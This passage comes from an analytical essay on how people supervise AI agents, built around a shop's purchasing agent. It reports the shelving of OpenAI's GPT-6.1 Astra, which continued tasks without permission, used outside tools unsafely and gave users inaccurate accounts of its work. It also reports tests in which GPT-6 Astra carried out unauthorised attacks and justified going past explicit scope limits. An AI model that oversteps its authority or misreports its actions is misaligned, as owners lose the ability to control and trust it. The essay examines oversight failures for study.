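Most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but as Gardhouse and colleagues explain, most of its duties apply only to high-risk ones. A system is high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, or if its intended use falls in one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. An agent that buys tea is not high-risk, but one that sifted the shop's job applications probably would be, since hiring is a listed use. In 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027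 for the listed areas and 2 August 2028 for products, so Article 14 does not yet bind anyone.

It is also unclear how a company would prove that its oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments. A checklist can confirm that there is a stop button, but only an experiment can show how often the person next to it notices that something is wrong.

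### How many agents one person can supervise

Researchers who studied people in charge of several robots, among them Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, developed a simple measure of capacity in the early 2000s. Fan-out is the number of robots, or agents, that one person can supervise:

F = N/I + 1

Here N is neglect time, how long an agent can work acceptably without attention, and I is interaction time, how long the person needs to deal with the agent. If N is 30 minutes and I is 5 minutes, then F is 7. After dealing with one agent, the person has 30 minutes before that agent needs attention again, enough time to spend 5 minutes on each of six others.

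Approving actions one at a time cuts neglect time to the interval between requests. If an agent asks for approval once a minute and each request takes a minute to judge, F is 1/1 + 1 = 2, so one person can supervise two agents. A company that hoped to have one employee supervise seven agents would need three or four employees.

Even this estimate is optimistic, because the formula holds only if requests arrive one at a time and switching between agents takes no time. If the person needs another minute to recall what each agent was doing, interaction time becomes two minutes and F falls to 1.5, so in practice the person can handle only one agent.

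The shop has only one agent, but its owner has other work to do, and approving 200 requests a day at two minutes each would take 6 hours and 40 minutes. People tend to cope by reading faster. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel. Those who had to approve all 18 of its actions spent an average of 142 seconds in total, or about eight seconds per action. At that speed, the owner would get through the day's requests in about 27 minutes. Someone can therefore have more requests than they can review properly and still have no backlog, because they keep approving them on time.

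Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used the company's model Claude to classify nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built on its models. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic thinks this is partly because approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Both figures are probably too high, since manual checks showed that Claude sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

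### Small error rates over many actions

A careful approver still misses things, and the misses accumulate. If 1 in 1,000 of the agent's 18,000 actions would do harm and the owner catches 90% of those, the expected number that get through is

18,000 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 1.8

If the misses are independent, the chance of at least one is about 83%. To reduce the expected number of misses to 0.1, the owner would have to catch 99.4% of the harmful requests, which are mixed in with 17,982 harmless ones.

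The same calculation applies to a tool that people use 18,000 times, but those uses might be spread across hundreds of people, each of whom looks at the result because they want something from it. With the agent, one person has 18,000 actions to approve or reject in three months, and nearly all of them should be approved.

If 99.9% of an agent's actions are safe, an owner who approves everything without reading it will be right 99.9% of the time. A high approval rate is therefore weak evidence of how carefully someone is checking. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) takes this as a sign that many click by reflex. They may, but perfect reviewers would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe.

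### Actions that are harmless one at a time

An owner who catches every request that is harmful on its own can still approve requests that are harmful in total, as with the twelve $900 orders that used up the rent money. If the agent asks 40 times over the 90 days to pay $900, and the owner approves each payment, the owner will have spent $36,000, which they would have refused as a single request.

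The owner judged 40 payments one at a time, with no chance to consider the total. Reading each request more carefully wouldn't have helped much, because the information that mattered was in the other 39.

A running total on each prompt would help with money, because the owner knows in advance that payments add up to total spending. Other cumulative effects are harder to display. The agent might tell one supplier how fast the tea sells, another when the shop's lease ends and a third that the usual wholesaler is late again. Each remark helps with a negotiation, but if the suppliers talk to each other, they can tell how badly the shop needs stock. Someone has to review the whole trajectory to find patterns like this.

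People seem to scrutinise larger units of work more closely than single actions. Claude Code sometimes presents a plan before it starts work, and Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. The two rates are only loosely comparable, because a user may reject a plan just to improve it, while most single commands leave little to improve. Still, a plan shows how the steps fit together, which a request to run one command does not.

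### Who really decides

Organisations have long dealt with approvers who know less than the people asking. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A manager may have the right to overrule every proposal, but they have little basis for overruling one they haven't looked into, and will usually accept the suggestion of a subordinate who has.

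In a simplified version of their model, the manager becomes informed about a share E of requests and decides those correctly. For the rest, the manager accepts the subordinate's proposal, which suits the manager with probability a. The share of requests that end well is

q = E + (1 − E) × a

Suppose the shop owner properly checks one request in ten, so E = 0.1. The owner has formal authority over all 200 of the day's actions but real authority over 20, and the agent effectively decides the other 180.

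The owner may have good reason to leave it that way. If 999 in 1,000 of the agent's proposals are fine, q is already 0.9991. Looking into the other 180 requests, at two minutes each, would take six hours a day and stop an average of 0.18 harmful actions a day, or one for every 33 hours of reading. That is worthwhile only if the average harmful action does more harm to the shop than the loss of 33 hours of the owner's time. Approving most requests without looking into them can therefore be sensible when nearly all of them are good, although it leaves the shop exposed if one of the bad ones is ruinous.

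Agents differ from employees in their incentives. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate whom the manager often overrules puts less effort into finding good projects, which gives the manager a reason to interfere less. A purchasing agent doesn't reduce its effort when it is overruled, so the drawbacks of checking are the time the owner spends reading and the delay while the agent waits for an answer. An employee also has a reputation to protect, and may point out the one request in a pile that the manager should read. The owner can't count on an agent to do this unless its designers built it to.

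### What happens when people supervise agents

Psychologists anticipated this problem well before AI agents existed. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge observed that automating routine work turns operators into supervisors and deprives them of the practice they need to take over when the system fails. Later research identified automation bias and complacency, in which people monitor a reliable system less closely. Much of that work was about cockpits and control rooms, but recent experiments with AI agents have found similar effects.

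In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. In some tasks the agent's code was correct, and in others it contained an error that made the visible checks fail. In the rest, the error was silent, meaning the code passed the checks but broke one of the requirements. The researchers had told participants that passing the checks didn't guarantee correct code.

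Participants fixed the silent errors in 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They readily noticed errors that made the checks fail. Participants who were better at programming got better results, but those with more experience with AI agents did not. This fits Bainbridge's concern, since the people best placed to supervise an agent are those who can do the work themselves.

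A visible failure may also make people more careful, though perhaps not for long. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent errors that came directly after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people.

That experiment concerned finished work, but Anthropic has tested the approval of individual actions, with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which was never run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check, which Anthropic was about to make the default, blocked 89% of the same commands.

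Anthropic had an interest in that result, because it was arguing for the automated check. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a disaster would not have harmed them, so people guarding their own files might do better. But the low stakes are less likely to explain the decline over a session, since they were just as low at the start.

Yan's participants did better. Seven of the simulated assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, and the 34 people who approved every action blocked 59.6% of these. Only seven of the 34 let the assistant post publicly that the user was travelling, but 30 let it phone the airport to confirm a flight. Many users might welcome that call even if they hadn't asked for it, so some of the actions participants let through were arguably not mistakes.

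If the shop owner performed like Yan's participants, about 7 of the 18 harmful actions in the earlier example would get through, and about 16 would if the owner performed like Anthropic's testers. These are not predictions for a real shop, but the 90% assumed earlier seems generous.

#### What changes with experience

Reviewers outside the laboratory also approve more over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 repeat reviewers through 11,429 reviews of code that agents had submitted to public software projects. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share of reviews that asked for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments per review fell by 22% between their earliest and latest reviews.

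Reviewers may have approved more of the agents' code because the agents got better. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality, so they can't rule this out. They think habit is more likely, because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut back their comments most. But reviewers who had good reason to trust the agents more would also have less to comment on. The submissions stayed about the same size. Approval of code written by people did not rise over the same period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

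Experienced users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval more often than new users do, but they also interrupt it more often. In Anthropic's usage data, people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Users with about 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, compared with around 9% for more experienced users. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent stops.

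Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but have moved from approving steps to watching and intervening. It argues that laws should not require a person to approve every action, since this would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic sells the agent and benefits when people let it run, but the experiments above make its argument plausible.

The interruption figures are weaker support for it than they appear. They show how often people stepped in, but not whether they did so in time or what they missed. As Anthropic acknowledges, experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. About a third of interruptions supplied technical context or corrections, and others happened because the agent was slow or the user wanted to take the next step themselves. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of software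 developers, also found that those who watch an agent and interrupt when needed read its approval requests less closely. Only 20% of developers logged or audited what their agents did. Some developers are therefore probably watching the agent instead of reading its requests, without checking its actions later.

### Keeping approval for rare and grave actions

One reply to these objections is that approval still works for actions that are rare, serious and easy to recognise, but people have used it for the wrong ones. A charity may require a second signature on any cheque over $5,000 but not on small expenses such as bus tickets. The two-person check on biometric matches applies the same idea. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, even when its automated check is running.

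The reply does solve the capacity problem. Anthropic's researchers estimated that 0.8% of the actions they examined were irreversible. At that rate the shop's agent would take 144 such actions in 90 days, fewer than two a day, and the owner could spend ten minutes on each. The real number would probably be higher, because nearly half of Anthropic's sample was software work, whereas a purchasing agent emails suppliers all day, and Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer. The owner would need a narrower list of actions to approve, perhaps only the emails that commit the shop to something.

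It is less certain that people would read those few requests properly. Most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved the planted command, even though it was grave, supposedly easy to recognise, and appeared only once. But it came among many routine prompts, so people may overlook a grave action only when it is rare among the requests they see, not just among the actions an agent takes.

Yan's study partly tests whether people become stricter when they get fewer requests. Another group of 35 participants set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. The rules reduced the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9, but participants approved 67% of the requests that went beyond the task, compared with 40% in the group asked to approve every action. So having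 fewer requests didn't make people stricter. It may even have reassured them that their rules were already protecting them, though Yan's data can't show this. The two groups aren't fully comparable, because the rules removed some actions before anyone saw a request and Yan recruited some of the second group later, without random assignment. The second group also still got about eleven requests in a few minutes, and none of these experiments tested a rate as low as two a day.

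A person or program must also identify the serious actions first. Yan tested a language model that sorted an agent's functions by their consequences, and found that a "never" rule based on its labels would have missed 14% of the functions it should have blocked. If an "ask" rule missed an action in the same way, the owner would not be asked to approve it. People may also try to get an action past the owner. The Singapore Consensus mentions work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks meant to wear reviewers down or show them harmless-looking summaries.

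Companies can make approval of grave actions more reliable. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests rotating reviewers, checking whether they spend less time on each request while approving just as many, and keeping approval away from anyone who gains from a yes. A large firm could do all of this, but the shop owner is the only reviewer and the person who most wants the shelves full by Friday, so the owner can't rotate reviewers or hand approval to someone with less at stake.

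For the shop, a workable list might include any contract longer than a month, any purchase on credit, and any order over $1,000. The owner can judge each of these from a page of facts before the shop owes anything. The list would not cover the 40 payments of $900, or the mistaken note from day 5, which seemed unimportant when the agent wrote it. The owner could limit the payments with a monthly cap, but would have to set it before the agent starts, when there is no particular payment to approve.

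## Giving authority in advance

A mandate is the set of goals, limits and conditions for consulting the principal that the principal fixes before an agent starts. A monthly spending cap is a small part of a mandate. Unlike an approval, which covers one action, a mandate covers all 18,000 of the purchasing agent's actions, including those the owner has never thought of. The owner does most of the work at the start, then makes some revisions when the mandate turns out to have left something out.

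### Authority within an accepted range

In 1951 the economist Herbert Simon asked why a firm would hire an employee when it could buy the particular services it needed. A contract for services names the work and the price in advance. In an employment contract, a worker accepts a wage and agrees to follow the employer's orders within a certain range, which Simon called the area of acceptance. A shop assistant expects orders to unpack boxes or serve customers, but not to paint the owner's house.

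Giving the employer authority in advance to choose the work suits both sides when the employer doesn't yet know what it will need and the worker doesn't much mind which job it is. Suppose a shop assistant can spend the day either serving or unpacking. The job the shop needs more that day is worth $200 to it and the other is worth $120, but the owner can tell which is which only in the morning. Under a contract that fixes the job in advance, the assistant does the more valuable job half the time, so the work is worth $160 a day on average. If the owner can choose each morning, it is worth $200. The owner can therefore pay up to $40 a day more for the right to choose, and the assistant will accept if the extra pay makes up for the nuisance of switching.

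A mandate for an AI agent also sets a range of actions and leaves the choice among them until later. Simon's employer makes that choice, but the shop owner leaves it to the agent, which has read the suppliers' replies and the day's stock figures. The range therefore has to exclude actions that a sensible employer would never have ordered.

### Why instructions run out

The computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield compared AI objectives with contracts in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019). Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't specify what each party must do in every circumstance. Nearly all contracts are incomplete because the parties can't foresee everything, some terms cost too much to write down, and a court couldn't verify whether others had been met. People who set goals for AI systems leave gaps for similar reasons.

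Contracts between people usually work anyway because laws and social norms fill the gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield used a standard example from AI safety, a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. If a vase stands in its path and the reward doesn't account for vases, the robot knocks it over. A human worker with the same job would walk around the vase, because people know that employers dislike breakages and may charge for them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concluded that AI systems would also need some way to draw on the norms that surround an instruction.

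A gap in an instruction can do more harm when the agent is good at everything the instruction does mention. Kolt quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's warning that an optimising system will often push whatever its objective omits to an extreme. Suppose the owner asks for full shelves and low prices, and suppliers charge a little less for deliveries at four in the morning. The agent soon schedules every delivery for four, because the owner never mentioned sleep. Goals that are hard to measure are especially likely to suffer. In Kolt's example, an agent running an online business makes a profit, which is easy to measure, but uses dubious practices to do it.

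### How much discretion to give

Since the owner can't write everything down, the agent needs some discretion. Economists study how much to give with a model that goes back to Bengt Holmström's work on delegation. In a simple version, the best action depends on a state s, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The agent sees s but the principal doesn't. The principal wants the action a to equal s, the agent prefers it higher by b, and the principal's loss is the squared error:

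L = (a − s)²

For the shop, let s be the right amount to spend in a week, in units of $10,000. If b is 0.2, the agent left to itself spends $2,000 too much every week.

If the owner decides without seeing s, the best guess is $5,000 every week, and the average loss is 1/12. If the agent decides freely, the loss is always b². The owner can also let the agent decide but cap its spending, and the best cap is 1 − b, or $8,000.

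That cap makes no difference in weeks when the shop needs less than $6,000, because the agent still overspends by $2,000. When the shop needs more, the agent spends exactly $8,000. The true need in those weeks lies between $6,000 and $10,000 and averages $8,000, so the cap is also the owner's best guess for them. The agent overspends freely in a share 1 − 2b of weeks, at a loss of b² each. In the others the error runs evenly from −b to b, which adds (2/3)b³ to the average. The total is

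b²(1 − 2b) + (2/3)b³ = b² − (4/3)b³

| Arrangement | Average loss | Loss if b = 0.2 | Typical weekly error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner decides without seeing s | 1/12 | 0.083 | $2,900 |
| Agent decides freely | b² | 0.040 | $2,000 |
| Agent decides, capped at 1 − b | b² − (4/3)b³ | 0.029 | $1,700 |

The typical error here is the square root of the average loss, converted into dollars. Free delegation is better than deciding blind when b is below about 0.29. Capped delegation is better than both for any b between 0 and 0.5. The cap falls as b grows, and at 0.5 the agent spends $5,000 every week, as the owner would have done without the agent.

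A rule for when the agent must ask the owner can work better than a plain cap. Suppose the agent must ask before spending more than $8,000, and the owner then works out what the shop needs. This eliminates the loss in the weeks when the agent asks and lowers the average loss to 0.024, but the owner has to study the stock in 40% of weeks.

### A bias nobody has measured

The owner can often guess the direction of a human buyer's b from how the buyer is paid. A buyer on commission will tend to buy too much, and one whose bonus depends on savings may buy too little. An AI agent isn't paid, so the owner can't infer b this way. Baum and colleagues therefore replace the conflict of interest in economic models with misalignment and drift, where an agent may have inherited or developed dispositions that depart from what the principal set. Here b only describes a pattern in the agent's choices, which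 the owner has to find by observing them.

A wrong guess about b can increase the owner's average loss. Suppose the owner assumes 0.2 and sets the cap at $8,000. If b is really 0.05, the average loss is 0.0046, nearly twice the 0.0025 loss with no cap. If b is really 0.4, the loss is 0.088, slightly worse than deciding blind. The bias might also be negative. An agent that gives up on a purchase after one unanswered email will buy too little, so the owner would need to set a minimum instead of a cap.

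In the model, b is one fixed number, but the agent's bias could differ between buying tea and negotiating credit. It could also change suddenly when the developer updates the agent. A month of good orders is therefore limited evidence about the next month, especially if the work changes.

Some errors don't come from bias. Kolt argues that harm from AI agents often comes from incompetence, as when a customer-service agent meets an unfamiliar case and misstates the company's policy. He found only limited, though growing, evidence that current agents pursue their own interests. Random mistakes add to the owner's loss even if the bias b is zero, and a spending cap stops only those that lead to overspending.

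### How the law reads an instruction

Agency law handles incomplete instructions differently, by requiring agents to read them sensibly. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), the main summary of US common law on the subject, distinguishes actual authority, which the principal has given, from the authority that outsiders may reasonably think an agent has. Actual authority includes acts necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives. If the owner asks a human buyer to restock the freezer, the buyer may also pay for refrigerated delivery.

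The agent must interpret instructions by inferring what the principal would reasonably want. Kolt explains that the agent must do this when it acts, even if the wording seemed clear when the principal gave the instructions. Suppose the owner orders 200 bags of ice for Saturday's street fair, and the town cancels the fair on Wednesday. A buyer who knows this and still buys the ice on Thursday has followed the wording of the order but has probably exceeded the authority it gave.

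An agent must sometimes ask for clarification, but too many questions would defeat the purpose of delegating. Kolt suggests training AI agents to be uncertain about their principal's goals, which gives them a reason to ask. Hadfield-Menell, Russell and others have developed this idea mathematically. But the agent has to be uncertain about the right things. If it is confident in a mistaken reading of its instructions, it will carry on without asking.

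#### Loyalty

Agents also owe their principals a duty of loyalty. They may not profit personally from the principal's transactions, help the other side, compete with the principal or use confidential information for other purposes. According to the Restatement, without this duty principals would have to give far more detailed instructions to close every gap that an agent could exploit.

The shop owner can't rely on this duty in the same way. Kolt points out that private, for-profit companies develop the most advanced agents, so an agent with no interests of its own may still favour someone else's. For example, the company that sells the purchasing agent might earn a commission from one wholesaler and design the agent to prefer that wholesaler. Kolt discusses requiring disclosure of such conflicts, and presuming disloyalty unless the agent can explain how its actions served the user. He concedes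 that turning loyalty into something software can follow is, to some extent, the alignment problem.

#### Passing authority on

An agent may appoint a subagent only if it reasonably believes that the principal consents, or if there is an emergency in which it can't reach the principal and must act to protect the principal's interests. The appointing agent is responsible to the principal for what the subagent does.

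An AI agent can create subagents in seconds. If a purchasing agent starts ten subagents to negotiate with ten suppliers and gives each its own $1,000 limit, together they can spend $10,000 that the agent was never authorized to spend. A mandate should therefore state whether the agent may create subagents and require them to share a single limit. Kolt also asks whether subagents should report only to the agent that started them or to the human principal as well. If they reported only to the agent, the principal would have to rely on that agent's summary.

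#### Rules in software

The legal scholar Deven Desai and the computer scientist Mark Riedl object to applying rules written for people directly to software. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026), they treat agency law as a list of harms to avoid and then look for engineering solutions. To limit authority, they recommend application programming interfaces (APIs), which define the requests that one program will accept from another. A human buyer can exceed a limit and face the consequences later, but a wholesaler's API could refuse any order above the account's limit. Desai and Riedl think such controls are arguably stronger than the law's.

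Desai and Riedl are probably right about fixed limits such as the $1,000 limit. But an interface that checks orders one by one would have accepted all twelve $900 orders, and no API can detect that the town has cancelled the fair. Desai and Riedl rely partly on value alignment, which means training a model to act on human values, and argue that computer scientists working on it have neglected loyalty and conflicts of interest. So they want much the same duty as Kolt. They disagree with him more about how far ordinary software already helps. Kolt expects agents to take unpredictable actions that are hard to monitor, while Desai and Riedl think software could be easier to monitor than people are.

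### Anticipatory oversight

Baum and colleagues combine the limits of the delegation model with the law's attention to purpose. They call their approach anticipatory oversight. The principal writes down the conditions under which the agent will act, checks the results against them, and revises them. Baum and colleagues call this document a normative agenda. It typically has four kinds of content, which the shop owner might fill in as follows:

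| Content | In the shop |
|---|---|
| Purposes, and which comes first if they conflict | Keep the 50 best-selling products in stock, even if that costs a little more |
| Boundaries of authority | Up to $1,000 an order and $4,000 a week, from approved suppliers |
| Considerations to weigh when the rules don't settle a case | The rent is due on the first, and the shop wants to keep its local baker |
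| Triggers for asking the owner | A supplier demands new terms, or monthly spending rises by a fifth |

Authority given in advance is more than a list of permissions because it includes considerations, which Baum and colleagues describe as reasons that normally hold but can give way to others. For example, the research leader's correspondence agent may usually decline unsolicited requests from journalists, but that permission lapses if the journalist is a long-standing collaborator. The principal could add this exception to the rule, but no list would include every such exception, so the agent needs to know why the rule exists.

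Many of these considerations come with the principal's roles, which can conflict, for instance when a student needs help on the day a funder expects a report. Baum and colleagues think the agenda has to address such conflicts explicitly, but the principal may not notice a conflict until the agent has already put one role ahead of the other.

#### Revising the agenda

The first version will have gaps, so Baum and colleagues propose a repeated cycle of specifying, running and inspecting. The principal might first test a draft on simulated cases. Once the agent is working, inspection can reveal expectations the principal didn't know they had, cases where the agenda didn't settle which consideration should take priority, and objections from other people. The shop owner might discover in week two that the agent has stopped buying from the baker, whose bread costs slightly more, and only then write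 down that they want to keep buying it.

The owner could review unusual orders every evening, patterns every month, and the whole agenda when something large changes, such as a second shop opening. Revisions also have to reach the agent quickly. If a change made on Tuesday takes effect a week later, the owner reviewing the agent's work on Wednesday will judge it against instructions the agent doesn't yet have.

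#### Where the agenda can fail

Baum and colleagues identify four points of failure. In a specification failure, the principal leaves out something that matters, such as the size of the freezer. In a translation failure, the principal states what matters, but the system can't represent it properly. For example, if the owner writes "prefer the local baker unless the bread has been late twice", the software might keep only a ranked list of suppliers and lose the exception. In a compliance failure, the agent has the instruction in a usable form but doesn't act on it. In an inspection failure, nobody checks what the agent did against the agenda, or the records are too poor to allow it.

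Each failure needs a different remedy. If the freezer overflows, writing a longer agenda helps the owner only if the old one left out the freezer's size. If the agent ignored a clear limit, the developer has to repair the system or someone has to enforce the limit from outside.

Baum and colleagues acknowledge that the approach is a lot of work for the principal, who has to write the agenda, review the agent's work against it and keep revising it. They also warn that documents and inspection records can create an illusion of control. An owner could file a report every month without changing what the agent does. They say deployers should postpone high-risk uses if agents can't yet take in such an agenda or people can't check the agents' work against it. The account also covers only a single human principal, so a shop with two owners who disagree would need something more.

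Baum and colleagues make a philosophical argument and haven't tested whether owners who write an agenda get better results than owners who set a few hard limits. The delegation model gives some reason to expect that they would, since an agent that understood the owner's purposes would have a smaller b and could safely have more discretion. But that assumes the agent acts on what the owner writes.

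### Mandates written by developers

The shop's agent also works under a mandate that its owner didn't write. Developers train their models to follow a general document that applies to every customer. Anthropic published a new one, *Claude's Constitution*, in January 2026. OpenAI has revised its own, the *Model Spec*, several times since 2024, including in December 2025. In Simon's model, workers decide which orders they are willing to accept, but an AI agent's developer sets those limits for it in these documents.

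Both documents rank the people who may give instructions. Anthropic's generally gives the most trust to Anthropic, then to the businesses that build products on the model, then to users. OpenAI's has a similar "chain of command". If the shop owner rents the agent from a software company, the owner usually can't grant permissions that the company has withheld.

The documents differ in how they handle gaps. Anthropic sets a few absolute prohibitions and otherwise relies mainly on the model's judgment. It wants the model to read requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and to consider people's deeper goals and unstated standards, much as human agents are expected to under agency law. Because waiting for an answer during a long task can waste a lot of time, Anthropic recommends that the model look for ways to ask while it keeps working, or make reversible choices, and take particular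 care just before a destructive action.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* is more explicit about scope. It says that a model working autonomously should keep within a scope agreed with the user or developer. That scope should cover the sub-goals the model may pursue, acceptable side effects such as spending, what private information it may access, and a time or condition at which it stops unless a person renews the task. The model should pause for approval before taking a step that would exceed the scope.

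OpenAI's approach should make it easier to tell whether an agent went too far, if someone defined the scope well. Anthropic's may do better in cases no one foresaw, but then the owner has less to check the agent's judgment against. The contrast is one of emphasis, because OpenAI lets context imply a scope and Anthropic also wants its model to respect limits on what people have authorised.

Both developers' rules for their models include some of the loyalty that Desai and Riedl found missing. OpenAI bars its model from pursuing OpenAI's revenue as a goal, and Anthropic lets businesses restrict what the model does for users but not turn it against users' basic interests. These rules still fall short of an agent's legal duty to one principal, since the model serves both the business that deploys it and the user.

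### What an employee knows without being told

In 2025 Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in its office. Desai and Riedl cite reports that it sold goods at a loss, turned down an offer far above the usual price, and stocked up on tungsten cubes for a fridge meant for snacks and drinks. Few employers would think to tell a new human assistant not to buy the cubes, because the assistant would already know what people buy from a snack fridge.

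Language models learn a great deal about human norms from text, and a current one would probably predict that people don't want their vases broken. The gap that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield described in 2019 has therefore narrowed for common knowledge, but it remains wide for facts particular to one shop, such as the time the baker gave the owner credit during a bad winter. An employee would hear that story within a month, but the agent will know it only if someone writes it down.

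After telling the agent, the owner also needs to know that it has understood. A manager can check an employee's understanding by talking with them, but this is less reliable with an AI agent because, as Kolt points out, researchers still don't know how to establish what an agent knows or whether it reports this accurately. The agent could explain very well why the rent matters and still spend the rent money the next day.

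A person who can explain why the rent matters will usually recognise a threat to it in an unexpected place, such as a supplier's new payment terms, although employees also agree to things and then fail to do them. A good explanation from an AI agent is weaker evidence that it will recognise such a threat. Baum and colleagues cite work by Kilov and others in which language models did well on ready-made ethical cases but struggled to pick out what mattered morally from a noisy context. A manager's question is also a ready-made case. An owner who asks about the rent has already pointed out what the agent would have to notice by itself among 200 emails.

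Trial runs are therefore a better check than questions. The owner could give the agent last December's stock records and see whether it sets aside enough money for January's rent. An agent that fails this test isn't ready, but one that passes might still behave differently in real use.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October because of scope failures in internal tests. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, says the model sometimes continued with tasks without asking permission and used outside tools when this was unsafe. It also gave users inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model didn't quite meet the company's bar on staying within scope.

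OpenAI's *Model Spec* already called for a pause before any step beyond the agreed scope. A clear written rule was therefore not enough to make the model follow it reliably, even though OpenAI both wrote the rule and trained the model.

The same model had become better at avoiding what OpenAI calls laziness, or stopping before a task is complete. Jain said it is difficult to balance persistence with staying within scope, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*. In the delegation model, laziness is a negative b and overreach is a positive b, so training that corrects laziness can go too far and produce overreach.

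Good employees can be persistent without exceeding their authority. A determined buyer will call every approved supplier and, if none can help, ask the owner about trying a new one. The trade-off between persistence and respect for limits in AI models may come from training that rewards finished tasks, since a model could then learn to treat a missing permission as an obstacle to get past. The published accounts don't establish whether this happened with GPT-6.1 Astra.

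#### Two tests of the earlier model

Results for the previous release, GPT-6 Astra, show how hard it is to measure a tendency to exceed authority. In one of its own tests, OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible tasks in which they could go beyond the target they had permission to work on. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and that GPT-6 Astra never did.

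The UK government's AI Security Institute found the opposite order in simulated cybersecurity exercises. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, GPT-6 Astra completed an unauthorised attack in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%. In some runs GPT-6 Astra continued after being told explicitly that anything not listed was out of scope. Sometimes it wrote in its reasoning that an action was out of scope, then justified going ahead on the grounds that the action seemed harmless or that nobody had expressly forbidden it.

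In Baum and colleagues' terms, those last cases look like compliance failures, because the model had evidently registered the limit. A human agent who reasoned this way would also be in the wrong under agency law. An agent may do only what the principal has authorised, so the lack of an express prohibition isn't enough.

The two tests covered different tasks, so their results don't contradict each other. The institute ran its exercises without OpenAI's standard safeguards and noted that the model might have behaved differently because it recognised a simulation. But a buyer who saw only OpenAI's result would have concluded that the newer model was better at staying within its authority. Neither test involved ordinary purchasing, so the shop owner still wouldn't know b.

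#### The next release

OpenAI planned to keep the same base model, look for the cause of the problem and train it further to reward the right behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. On 17 November it released GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports the company's claim that the new model follows users' directions more closely when it makes slides, documents and spreadsheets. A model that follows such directions can still act beyond its authority.

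OpenAI had also paused training of its most capable models after a separate incident, and resumed only once it had cut off their internet access. Cutting off access works even if a model misreads or disregards its mandate. The shop's separate bank account with a spending cap would work the same way.

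## Finding out what the agent did

A bank can enforce a spending cap, but nothing enforces most of an agent's mandate in this way. If the agent drops the local baker, or tells a supplier that the shop's lease is ending, nothing stops it, and the owner can correct what it did only after finding out.

### What the agent knows and the owner doesn't

Economists call it information asymmetry when one party to an arrangement knows things that matter to the other party but that the other party doesn't know. Kolt puts it first among the problems that AI agents share with human agents.

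The economist Kenneth Arrow distinguished hidden action from hidden information. With hidden action, the principal can't observe what the agent does, such as whether it compared five prices for tea or took the first one it found. With hidden information, the principal may see the action but lacks the facts to judge it. An order for tea at $12 a box looks fine to a shop owner who never saw the email offering it at $10. The owner also can't judge the agent by results alone, because luck affects them. The shelves may be empty because the agent bought badly or because of a port strike.

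Hidden action is the smaller problem with software, because the harness can record every function the agent calls. But reading all 18,000 entries at two minutes each would take 600 hours. That would defeat the purpose of delegating the purchasing, so the owner has to decide what to check.

### Checking the work or checking the results

In 1979 the management scholar William Ouchi argued that an organisation can control workers' behaviour if it understands the process, and can control their results if it can measure them. In a tin-can factory, managers know which steps produce a good can, so a supervisor can watch workers carry them out. In a fashion boutique, nobody can write down how a good buyer chooses next season's dresses, but the owner can count what sells.

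Neither method works well in a research laboratory, because no one knows the steps that lead to a discovery and its value may take years to appear. Ouchi thought such organisations had to rely on shared values, an approach he called clan control. They select people carefully, let them absorb the values of the profession over a long period, and then mostly trust them.

The purchasing agent's work includes all the combinations:

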